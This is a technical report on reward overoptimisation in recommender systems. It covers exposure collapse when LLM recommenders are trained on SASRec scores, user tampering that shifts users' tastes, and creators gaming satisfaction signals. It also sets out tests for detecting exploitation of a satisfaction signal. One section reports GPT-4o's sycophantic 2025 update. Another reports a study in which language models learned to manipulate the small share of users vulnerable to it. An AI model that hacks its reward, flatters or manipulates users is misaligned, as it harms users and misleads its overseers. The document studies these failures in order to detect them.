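σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all items that are relevant to a given request. The formula has two limits because a policy can't gain much without moving from its starting point, and can't benefit from moving further than the data supports. With σ = 1 and p = 0.01, the data limit is 3.3 for 10,000 comparisons and 4.5 for a million, so a hundred times as much data raises it by only about 37%.

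To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true preferences, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest true reward each reached with best-of-n. For the smallest reward model, growth with the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks and growth with ln M explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57%, so the returns to more data clearly diminish fast.

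The researchers recommend letting K grow in line with ln(pM). For best-of-n, K is roughly ln n − 1, so a model with 100 relevant comparisons would support a choice among hundreds of candidates but not millions. This is only a rough guide for recommenders, because the theory treats each item's quality as unrelated to any other's, while a satisfaction model can learn from similar items. In both this study and Gao and colleagues' study, a model supplied the true preferences, so neither covers the further errors that occur when people's answers don't reflect what they value.

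### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

The most direct evidence from recommenders comes from language models that recommend items by generating their names. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReRe, which takes a list of items someone has bought or reviewed and generates 16 candidates for the next one. Each candidate receives a reward, and training makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely.

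Tan and colleagues compared four rewards:

- an exact-match reward, which is 1 for the item the person actually chose next and 0 for anything else
- the same reward with an extra penalty for wrong items that the model considered likely
- the similarity in meaning between the generated title and the title of the item the person chose
- the score that SASRec, a conventional recommender trained on users' histories, gives the generated item

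The table shows how often the correct item was among the top ten recommendations on two Amazon datasets. The last row shows SASRec's results when it makes the recommendations itself.

| Reward | Industrial products | Toys |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with ranking penalty | 17.1% | 11.3% |
| Exact match | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Similarity in meaning | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| SASRec's score | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| *SASRec alone* | 10.9% | 5.8% |

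With the last two rewards, the average reward kept rising during training while accuracy fell. The exact-match reward has an advantage in this comparison because it measures the same thing as the test. Someone might be equally happy with a near-identical toy, but the test would count it as wrong. But this advantage can't explain why accuracy fell during training.

In the last two rows, the trained model is less accurate than SASRec. A policy that fully maximised SASRec's score for each person would recommend the same items as SASRec and be just as accurate, so SASRec's own mistakes can't fully explain what went wrong. Training must have raised the score without teaching the model SASRec's ranking for each person.

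*MiniOneRec* (2025) reported a similar result. Adding SASRec's scores to its reward made recommendations much less accurate while the reward increased, and the paper suggests reward hacking as the cause. Neither study identified which part of the score the model was exploiting.

### Exposure collapse

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) investigated this question in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*. They call a score like SASRec's a *collaborative* reward because it comes from patterns in many users' behaviour. They used Amazon data on beauty products (15,750 test users and 7,819 items) and sports products (19,679 test users and 10,052 items), and tried two ways of naming items for the language model. Semantic IDs are short sequences of codes based on an item's description, so similar items have similar names. Atomic IDs give each item a single unique symbol.

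In each of the four settings, the researchers first trained a small language model to predict the next item from people's histories. They then trained it with reinforcement learning for 400 steps, using SASRec's score as the reward and leaving SASRec unchanged. They repeated each run three times and averaged the results.

Besides measuring accuracy, they counted how many different items the model ranked first for at least one user. They defined *exposure collapse* as a fall of at least 30% in this number. The table gives the results with Semantic IDs. The hit rate is the share of users whose next item was in the top ten.

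| Reward | Beauty: hit rate | Beauty: different top items | Sports: hit rate | Sports: different top items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 8.51% | 1,317 | 4.73% | 840 |
| Random numbers | 8.49% | 1,313 | 4.76% | 840 |
| Exact match with ranking penalty | 8.76% | 1,659 | 4.95% | 788 |
| SASRec's score | 8.43% | 837 | 4.18% | 169 |

On beauty products, the number of different top items fell from 1,317 to 837 while the hit rate hardly changed, so a team that monitored only accuracy would have missed the drop. On sports products, the number fell by 80%, and the hit rate also fell significantly. With Atomic IDs, the number of different top items fell from 857 to 544 for beauty and from 463 to 168 for sports, with no significant change in the hit rate.

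The other rewards serve as controls. Random rewards changed almost nothing, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't cause the collapse. The exact-match reward didn't cause a collapse either, although its runs with Semantic IDs used a different learning rate, which weakens that comparison. When SASRec ranked the items directly, it put 3,407 different beauty products first across the same users, more than four times as many as the language model trained on its scores. SASRec clearly distinguished between users' tastes, but much of that information didn't reach the language model.

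The average hit rate also hid losses for some users. Among users whose next item was between the 20th and 80th percentiles of popularity, the hit rate fell in all four settings, by between 9% and 56%. With Semantic IDs, it fell from 3.46% to 3.15% for beauty products and from 1.23% to 0.54% for sports. For beauty products, the overall hit rate stayed almost level because these users already had a low hit rate and so contributed little to the average.

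### The part of the score that everyone shares

The researchers split SASRec's score for user u and item i into two parts:

r(u, i) = m(i) + ε(u, i)

The *item mean* m(i) is the item's average score across users' histories, which the researchers estimated from a sample of 4,000. The user-specific part ε(u, i) is the user's score for the item minus that average. Suppose a bestselling shampoo averages 8 and scores 8.5 for one user, while a beard oil averages 3 and scores 6 for the same user. The shampoo has the higher total score, but the beard oil has the higher user-specific part, 3 compared with 0.5.

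When trained on the item mean alone, the model recommended only 32 different beauty products in first place, and its hit rate fell to 3.18%. When trained on the user-specific part alone, it recommended 1,830. The researchers also varied the weight on the item mean while keeping the user-specific part fixed. Doubling this weight reduced the number of different top items from 837 to 358, and each reduction in the weight raised the number, in all four settings. This is strong evidence that the item mean contributes to the collapse, although the experiments can't show how much of it the mean causes.

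SASRec's own rankings include the same item means and remain diverse, so the means become a serious problem only during training. The researchers don't test why. A likely reason is that an item's mean pushes the model in the same direction for every user, so its effect adds up over thousands of examples. The user-specific parts push in different directions for different users, and the model has to learn which histories go with which items to benefit from them. A few hundred steps may be enough to learn the item means but not these user-specific patterns.

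Comparing candidates within one user's group doesn't prevent this. It cancels differences between users, such as how generously they rate, but differences between item means remain in every comparison.

### Two corrections and their costs

Li, Dong and colleagues propose two corrections. Both change the reward and leave SASRec unchanged. *Centring* subtracts each item's mean score, so the model trains only on the user-specific part. *Standardisation* also divides the result by the item's standard deviation across users, so that items whose scores vary widely don't dominate. A minimum value for the standard deviation keeps the method from magnifying tiny differences.

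The table compares them with other methods, again with Semantic IDs.

| Reward or method | Beauty: hit rate | Beauty: different top items | Sports: hit rate | Sports: different top items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec's score | 8.43% | 837 | 4.18% | 169 |
| With ten times the KL penalty | 8.43% | 847 | 4.26% | 192 |
| With a penalty on popular items | 8.52% | 1,377 | 4.47% | 349 |
| With half the item mean removed | 8.50% | 1,349 | 4.56% | 364 |
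| Centring | 8.13% | 1,830 | 4.33% | 699 |
| Standardisation | 8.18% | 1,915 | 4.64% | 1,652 |

A KL penalty ten times as strong hardly helped, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that such penalties don't improve the trade-off. Both corrections increased the variety of top items in all four settings and across four scoring models. They also helped users whose next item was moderately popular. With standardisation, the hit rate for these users was 1.3 to 2.8 times as high as with the uncorrected score.

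The corrections can also lower the hit rate. On beauty products with Semantic IDs, each left the overall hit rate significantly lower than before reinforcement learning, and centring also left it significantly lower than the uncorrected score did. The drop was largest for users whose next item was popular. Their hit rate was 14.2% with standardisation, compared with 15.6% with the uncorrected score. In the other three settings, centring gave a higher overall hit rate than the uncorrected score.

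Removing half of the item mean looks like the better compromise for beauty products, because it restored the original variety with almost no loss of accuracy. On sports products, the same setting recovered much less variety than standardisation. A team would therefore have to tune the fraction removed for its own data.

It is unclear whether the collaborative reward is worth correcting. Training with the exact-match reward gave a higher hit rate than training with either corrected version in three of the four settings. The corrected versions did better only for sports products with Atomic IDs.

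### Does this apply to satisfaction models?

In these experiments, both the reward and the test are based on interactions. SASRec predicts which item a person will choose next, and the hit rate measures whether the recommender predicted that choice. None of the studies collected survey answers, so they can't show what happens to satisfaction when a recommender trains on predicted satisfaction.

The mechanism could still apply. Any score for a user and an item combines the item's average across users with a user-specific part, and the average is probably easier to learn from. The average may matter even more in a satisfaction model, because a platform that gets one answer per user every few months has little evidence about individual tastes. Any bias towards popular videos would also be part of the average.

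The corrections carry over less well, because the item mean reflects something different in a satisfaction model. For SASRec, it partly reflects popularity, which accounted for 38% of the variation in item means for beauty products and 67% for sports. For a satisfaction model, the mean also reflects real quality, since some videos please almost everyone who watches them and others disappoint almost everyone.

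Suppose a model predicts a 30% chance that a user will be satisfied with the grapefruit scare story and an 80% chance for the plainer article. Across all readers, the averages are 20% and 83%. Centring would give the scare story a reward of +10 points and the plainer article −3, so training would favour the story that usually disappoints people. Centring would also remove much of what the platform built the model to learn. The platform would do better to reduce the errors in the item means, for example by weighting survey answers for nonresponse, and to reward variety separately.

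How strongly a platform optimises the score also matters. When Meta modestly boosted videos with a high predicted interest match, people saw more niche videos, the opposite of exposure collapse, though this may also be because its survey question asks about a personal match. Google's system is closer to these experiments because it trains a policy on a learned score for weeks. If the satisfaction head rates certain videos highly for almost everyone, the policy will probably learn to recommend them widely. This helps users if the videos deserve their ratings, but the reward is just as high if they don't.

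## How users and creators change in response to the signal

Even a satisfaction model that predicts today's survey answers perfectly can become a bad training signal, because users' tastes change with what the recommender shows them and creators change what they make to suit what the platform rewards.

### Making users easier to please

Suppose a user is satisfied with 60% of the plain health explainers they see and 30% of the food scare stories. After five scare stories they become anxious about food. From then on they are satisfied with 80% of the scare stories, because each one feels like a useful warning. A ranker that considers only the next item always picks an explainer. A system rewarded for total satisfaction over n items compares

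explainers only: 0.6n

scare stories only: 5 × 0.3 + 0.8 × (n − 5)

The second total is larger once n reaches 13. If the system instead counts all future items with a discount factor γ, scare stories have the higher total when γ is above about 0.90. This happens even though the user answers every survey honestly and the satisfaction model predicts the answers correctly both before and after the change.

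Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this *user tampering*. They trace two causal paths from a recommendation to the reward. On the first, which designers want, the recommendation suits the user's current interests and the user responds well. On the second, the recommendation changes the user's opinions, which leads to better responses to later recommendations. A designer can't simply block the second path, because the recommender has to learn from users' responses, which depend on their opinions.

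They define a policy as exploiting user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend from the same training if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. In the example, a policy trained without that effect would show only explainers.

Ranking one step at a time removes the incentive to give up satisfaction now for more later. The ranker can still change people's tastes as a side effect, though, and some harmful influence increases reward only over a short horizon. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give clickbait as an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, since it increases engagement now but reduces trust in the platform later. A longer horizon takes that loss into account, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But the researchers also study a simple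 case with two possible sets of tastes and a one-way change between them. They prove that if the average reward after the change is higher than any policy could earn without it, a long enough horizon always favours the change. Adjusting the horizon can therefore reduce one kind of influence while encouraging another.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as still largely experimental in production recommenders. One exception is Google's satisfaction reward, which includes a discounted share of later engagement. A platform that ranks one step at a time also favours versions that make users easier to please if it keeps whichever version scores best after a month of testing. However, it compares far fewer versions than reinforcement learning does.

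### Two simulations

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users who weigh keeping their current tastes against adopting new ones they expect the feed to satisfy better. The researchers also made users' choices less random in two regions of taste, so a recommender could get more reward from users whose tastes moved there. They trained one policy to maximise the next reward and another, with reinforcement learning, to maximise total reward.

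The table shows the total value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of tastes. The last column shows the results for a policy that the researchers trained on the sum of the three scores.

| Tastes used to judge the items | One-step policy | Long-horizon policy | Long-horizon policy trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
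| Tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon policy scored best of the three when judged by users' tastes at the time, but worst on the other two measures. It moved users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The one-step policy did the same to a lesser degree.

The paper calls the first row "engagement", but in the simulation it is the item's value to the user at that moment. The result therefore applies equally to a perfectly accurate satisfaction signal, since a survey taken after each item would also measure only that momentary value.

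The researchers also trained a model to predict, from logged choices alone, how users' tastes would change under each policy. Its predictions correctly ranked the ordinary long-horizon policy below the one trained on all three scores, but they overestimated how well the ordinary policy would satisfy users' initial tastes. The predicted score on that measure was 1.28, and the true score was −0.08.

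Kasirzadeh and Evans built a smaller simulation in which a recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They assumed that seeing an article from the opposing side raises a partisan user's probability of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. They then trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation.

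With left-wing users, the recommender inferred their preferences in roughly the first quarter of the session. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed centrists what they already preferred. The pattern also appeared with simulated users who were not in the training data.

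A crude policy that recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source earned similar rewards to the trained policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training produced a policy that tampers with users, even though a safer one would have done about as well. But the random phase also shows partisans some opposing articles, so the crude policy benefits from polarisation too, and the comparison doesn't show how much tampering adds to the reward.

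Both simulations show that a learning algorithm can find this strategy when it is available and increases its reward. They don't show whether the strategy exists on real platforms, because the researchers wrote the rules by which tastes change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, and that not all real settings will be like this.

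### Evidence from real users

The best evidence that a deployed feed can change people comes from an experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The switch had no significant effect on party identification or on hostility between parties.

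Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. This matters for a satisfaction signal because the accounts someone follows also shape what the recommender can show them later. But the experiment compares two feeds, so it can't show whether X's training favoured these changes because they raised later engagement.

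*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 8,883 people on a site that resembled YouTube. In three of them, people chose up to five videos from recommendations that were either balanced or mostly on the same political side as the last video. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and for how long, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and the researchers don't rule out effects from long exposure or on small vulnerable groups.

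Changes in listening and browsing can also outlast their cause. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a six-week study of Spotify users in which the effect of encouraging people to explore unfamiliar music faded gradually but left some change in their profiles. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a large platform in which a temporary campaign changed users' behaviour and the recommender learned from it. Engagement remained different after the campaign ended. Part of what persists may be a change in the recommender's model of the user rather than in the user's tastes.

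Together, these studies make it credible that recommendations affect later behaviour, with modest average effects over weeks. None of them tests whether a system trained for long-run satisfaction learns to use this influence. Outside researchers would struggle to find out, partly because they see only a biased fraction of the data the recommender receives. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) notes this limitation in its study of Amazon book ratings, which examines how much effort it takes users to show the recommender that their preferences have changed.

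### Which changes are acceptable?

One objection is that every recommendation changes tastes, often for the better. If a video gets someone interested in astronomy, few people would call that manipulation. Carroll, Foote and colleagues agree that a system shouldn't avoid all influence, since changing people is the purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. The difficulty is deciding which judgement counts when a person would judge the change differently before and after it. Their paper compares eight possible standards for deciding this.

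| Tastes used to judge each recommendation | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user's at that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Ignores objections the user had before the change |
| The user's at the start | Can keep people from changing their minds, or push them towards goals they come to dislike |
| Those the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that path |
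| The user's at that moment, provided that tastes develop as they would without the system | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| The user's at that moment, looking one step ahead | Can still favour clickbait |
| One set of tastes chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set of tastes the user could have | May permit only inaction when they disagree |

A policy meets the last standard, *unambiguous desirability*, if it is at least as good as having no system, judged by every set of tastes the user could reach. In the health example, the scare-story policy fails if the user, before becoming anxious, would rather have no recommender than a feed full of scares. Showing someone astronomy videos passes if they would have found the feed at least as good as no recommender even without developing the interest.

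A platform that surveys users right after each item and retrains often is close to the first standard, while one that trains a satisfaction model once and keeps using it moves towards the third. Neither company policy nor the survey question determines which standard is right. Regular retraining doesn't solve the problem either, because a user whose tastes have changed may sincerely ask for more of the same content.

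The score based on random recommendations in Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' simulation is an attempt at the fourth standard. Random recommendations are an imperfect stand-in for having no recommender, since they also influence people. A platform could start by recording what users say they want more and less of, then asking again months later. If many users now welcome something they had asked not to see, a person should review how the feed changed their preferences before the platform counts the change as a success.

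### Creators learn what scores well

Careful creators often list their sources at the end of a video. Suppose 200 of 1,000 health videos have a list and satisfy 90% of their viewers, while the other 800 have none and satisfy 50%. A satisfaction model that predicts 90% for videos with a list and 50% for the rest is accurate.

Adding a list takes a minute, so once creators notice that it helps, they add one to half of the careless videos. The videos with lists now include 200 careful ones, which satisfy 90% of viewers, and 400 careless ones, which satisfy 50%. The average is 63%, but the model still predicts 90%. Retraining lowers the prediction to 63%, but the list no longer distinguishes careful videos from careless ones, so the prediction for the careful videos is now 27 points too low.

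Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, model how much of this a platform should expect. Two creators compete for first place under a weighted sum of signals, and each can spend effort on raising any signal without improving the item. If the cost of faking signal j is ½ · Aⱼ · eⱼ², where eⱼ is the effort, each creator's best effort is

eⱼ = f · wⱼ / Aⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight on the signal, Aⱼ is how hard it is to fake, and f is how much a small rise in score increases the chance of ranking first. A creator keeps adding effort, eⱼ, until the extra chance of ranking first, f · wⱼ, equals the extra difficulty, Aⱼ · eⱼ. If two signals have equal weights and one is ten times easier to fake, creators will fake it ten times as much.

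In this model both creators fake equally, so the ranking doesn't change. The creators waste effort, but users lose nothing. This result depends on faking being equally hard for both. In the source-list example only the careless creators gain, because the careful ones already had lists. Equal faking can also still affect a system with a fixed threshold. If it raises every prediction, more videos pass Google's cut-off of 0.75 although viewers are no happier.

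*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can both improve quality and use tricks that annoy users. The table uses one version of the paper's simplest example. The platform's score is quality plus tricks, a creator's cost is quality plus a tenth of the tricks, and the user's benefit is 1 plus quality minus tricks. Users leave if their benefit is below zero.

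| Content | Quality | Tricks | Score | Creator's cost | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest improvement | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Tricks only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Improvement with tricks | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.65 | 0 |

Content improved without tricks loses to content that is worse but easier to make. To score higher, a creator adds more tricks and only enough quality to keep users from leaving, so quality and tricks rise together and users gain nothing. With random recommendations, creators would make only basic content and users would get a benefit of 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking can leave users worse off than random recommendations, although in this example the result depends on basic content already having some value to users.

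They also look for the link between quality and tricks in ratings of tweets, and find a weak positive correlation (0.13 in the engagement feed) between an author's anger and the number of favourites. The correlation is poor evidence about quality because favourites are a form of engagement, which anger could attract directly.

A good satisfaction model weakens these incentives, since it should penalize tricks that annoy people. Creators can still benefit from anything that raises survey answers without making the item better, such as praising viewers for their good judgement. There is some evidence that publishers respond to ranking changes. According to leaked Facebook documents that Milli, Pierson and Garg quote, European political parties felt that an algorithm change had forced them to "skew negative in their communications".

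### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and began a full rollback the following Monday.

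OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on a mixture of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the company said the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably increased the sycophancy further. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the new signal was not the only cause.

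OpenAI failed to catch GPT-4o's sycophancy in testing because the tests measured much the same thing as the new reward. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the user results. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

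Later experiments suggest that users' approval was sincere. In two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Even a model that predicted their ratings perfectly would have rewarded flattery, and so would a survey question like Meta's about how likely people are to return.

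Averages can also obscure which users are affected. Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate that 2% while behaving appropriately with the rest.

A chatbot can flatter users more easily than a recommender can, because it writes its own answers and can respond to whatever each user has just said, while a recommender has to wait for creators to supply flattering items. People also rate a chatbot's answers to their own questions, which makes agreement especially pleasant. But a chatbot's behaviour may be easier to undo. OpenAI restored the earlier model in about a day, but a platform that restores an old ranker still has users who follow the accounts the newer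 one recommended and creators who have learned to make what it rewarded.

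## Testing whether a satisfaction signal is being exploited

A team needs evidence from outside the satisfaction model to tell whether a recommender is exploiting it, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows. The easiest tests use small samples before launch. Live tests need far more users, and some effects take months to appear.

### Sweeping the alignment weight

In a sweep of the alignment weight (κ), a team can compare two numbers for each version of the ranker. One is the average satisfaction that the model predicts for the items the ranker puts on top. The other is the share of people who say those items satisfied them. Old survey answers can't supply the second number, because they concern items that the old ranker chose. The team needs fresh answers from a paid panel or a small slice of live traffic. The results might look like this:

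| κ | Predicted satisfaction | Fresh survey answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 74% | 73% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 78% | 75% | 3 |
| 0.4 | 83% | 74% | 9 |
| 0.8 | 89% | 67% | 22 |

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) measures overoptimisation by a similar gap, between the scores of the reward model used in training and those of a held-out one. Picking the highest predictions produces a gap even when satisfaction rises, as at κ = 0.2, so a gap alone doesn't prove harm. The team should use the survey answers to choose κ and treat a fast-growing gap as a warning.

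With 1,000 answers per version, each share has a margin of error of about three percentage points. That is precise enough to detect the fall at 0.8 in this sweep, but not to distinguish 0.1 from 0.4. At Kuaishou's response rate, collecting 1,000 answers takes at least ten million views, so a panel may be more practical.

The same answers allow a calibration check, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends alongside held-out human judgements. If the average prediction matches the share of answers reporting satisfaction for most items, but exceeds it for items that moved up the feed, the ranker is promoting items whose satisfaction the model overestimates. Neither check can detect effects that develop slowly or errors in the answers.

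### Splitting the predictions into parts

A prediction for user u and item i has an overall average m and three further parts:

ŝ(u, i) = m + a(u) + b(i) + c(u, i)

Here a(u) is how far the user's average lies from m, b(i) is the same for the item, and c(u, i) is what remains, the match between them. Suppose the model makes these predictions:

| | Explainer | Scare story | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
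| Ana | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Ben | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The user part is 0.20 above or below the average, the item part 0.10 and the match 0.05. Squaring each number and dividing by the total of the squares gives their shares of the variation, which are 76%, 19% and 5%. A real calculation should score the same few thousand items for each of a few thousand users. Logged views would mix the parts together, because the recommender chose which items each user saw.

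If the part of a score that depends only on the user is large, it can raise AUC without improving anyone's feed. Language models that judge answers have the same problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites an audit of 5,000 prompts in which a judge's overall correlation with the labels made it look much better at picking the best of four answers than it was, because much of the agreement came from differences between prompts.

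If the item part is large, training may push the same items to everyone, as in Li, Dong and colleagues' experiments on exposure collapse. The split doesn't measure how accurate the predictions are, so the team should also test whether each part helps to predict survey answers that the model didn't train on. If the match part doesn't help, the model has no useful information about personal taste, even if its AUC is high.

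### Measuring how widely the feed shows items

Counting the different items in people's feeds can miss a collapse. Suppose two rankers each show 100 different videos. One shows them equally often, while the other gives half of all views to a single video. A better measure is the effective number of items:

1 / Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is item i's share of views. It is 100 for the first ranker and about 4 for the second. Both rankers need the same users and the same number of recommendations, because larger samples contain more items.

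The team should also group items by their popularity before the change, then compare each group's views and survey answers before and after it. If less popular items lose views although the people who see them are as satisfied as before, the ranker is probably relying too much on item averages. A narrower feed isn't always worse, and a ranker can exploit the signal while spreading its recommendations over thousands of slightly misleading videos.

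### Reviewing the highest predictions

Reviewers can spot flaws that nobody thought to measure. The team lists the items with the highest predicted satisfaction and those that rose most as κ increased. It then mixes in ordinary items and asks reviewers to judge them all without knowing which are which.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Anyone reading a page of its highest-scoring answers would probably notice the pattern. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that training language models for factual accuracy made their summaries too short, while training for summary quality made them too long. Combining several reward models didn't prevent this, because they all made similar errors.

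If 10% of the top items share a flaw, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. But reviewers need several examples to recognise a pattern, and a sample of 200 would contain about 20. For language models, *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to search for answers that the reward model overrates and another to detect them. The search is easier for a recommender team, which can score its existing items and sort them.

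Reviewers can't judge how well a video suits someone else, and they see it outside that person's feed. A food safety video that is harmless on its own may be the tenth such video a worried viewer has seen that day.

### Estimating results from old logs

Off-policy estimation uses records from the old ranker to predict how a new one would perform. It weights each recorded result by

probability that the new ranker shows the item / probability that the old ranker showed it

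Christakopoulou and colleagues use this ratio in training, but it works poorly for testing satisfaction. Suppose the old ranker shows an explainer once in 10,000 recommendations and the new one shows it once in 100. Each old view then gets a weight of 100. Ten million old recommendations contain about 1,000 views of the explainer. With one survey answer per 10,000 views, probably none of the answers are about it. If the old ranker never showed an item, weighting can't make up for the missing data.

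Filling in the missing answers with the satisfaction model's predictions would bring back the errors the team is trying to find. Off-policy estimates can help reject versions that would sharply reduce clicks, but they can't replace a live survey.

### Surveying both groups in a live test

In an A/B test, both groups should get the same question at random points in the feed, about items their own ranker chose. A rule such as Kuaishou's, which surveys only people who have watched for a while, can bias the comparison. If the new ranker makes more people leave in the first few seconds, those views drop out of the survey and the share of satisfied answers can rise. The team should also compare the groups' response rates and weight the answers to adjust for nonresponse.

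A standard formula gives the number of answers that each group needs:

n = 16 · p(1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the satisfied share and δ is the difference to detect. This n gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level. For a 1% relative rise from 70%, δ is 0.007 and n is about 69,000. At one answer per 10,000 views, each group needs about 690 million views, or a week of viewing by about a million people who each watch 100 videos a day. A platform with ten million daily views would need more than four months, even with every user in the test.

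Halving δ quadruples n, so smaller effects take many more answers to detect. Detecting a relative rise of 0.23%, the size of Google's gain in satisfied engagement, would take about 1.3 million answers per group. Nonresponse weights increase the number further. In the earlier example with frequent and rare answerers, the 50 weighted answers are only as precise as about 32 equally weighted ones. Weights that uneven would raise the 69,000 answers needed to about 107,000.

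Showing the survey ten times as often within the test would cut the views needed by 90% if people kept responding at the same rate. But it would interrupt them more, which could lower both response rates and satisfaction.

### Scoring the test with a second model

Because survey answers are scarce, teams often score a test with a second learned model, as Google did. The model predicts an answer for every view, so random variation affects the result much less. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024), a paper on video ranking, reports a 0.12% gain in a long-term satisfaction metric, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06% to 0.18%. A survey in which 70% of answers were "satisfied" would need about nine million answers per group to give an interval that narrow.

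The second model should differ from the one used in training, but using different features and a different architecture removes only some of the shared errors. In the earlier example, a platform picks the best of 1,000 items, and satisfaction and error vary equally. The chosen item has a predicted satisfaction of 4.6 and a true satisfaction of 2.3. If half of the error variance is common to both models, the second model's score averages about 3.4, so comparing the two scores reveals only half of the overestimate.

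Eisenstein and colleagues showed this with reward models for language. They pretrained five models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times on the same data. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out examples. But when one of them picked the best of several answers, the models that shared its pretraining rated its choices higher than the others did.

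Satisfaction models can share errors through their survey data. Nonresponse bias and gaps in what the survey covers affect both models, whatever their architecture. Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Afrin and Shihab give a formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth:

J / ( 1 + (J − 1)ρ )

where J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In one of their audits, four judges were worth about 1.5.

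They also prove that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge adds 0.1 to the score of any video with a list of sources. The scores would be the same if those videos really were 0.1 more satisfying, so comparing the judges can't distinguish the two cases. That requires evidence from outside the judges, such as survey answers from people who usually ignore surveys but were paid to respond.

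An evaluator built on behaviour has different weaknesses. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, a study of AI summaries in web search, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who spends a long time on a page after reading a summary may have found the summary inadequate, or may have become curious to read more.

A team can use real answers to correct the second model:

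estimate = average prediction over all views + average of (answer − prediction) over surveyed views

If the surveyed views are representative, the second term removes the model's average error, but the estimate again depends on scarce answers. If the model explains 20% of the variation in answers, the number of answers needed per group falls only from 69,000 to about 55,000.

### Keeping a holdout group

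A holdout group is a random set of users who stay on the old system for months after everyone else has moved to the new one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts, mostly from 15 online platforms. The participants largely agreed that effects rarely change direction between a short test and a long one. They thought published reports exaggerate such reversals because they make more interesting stories.

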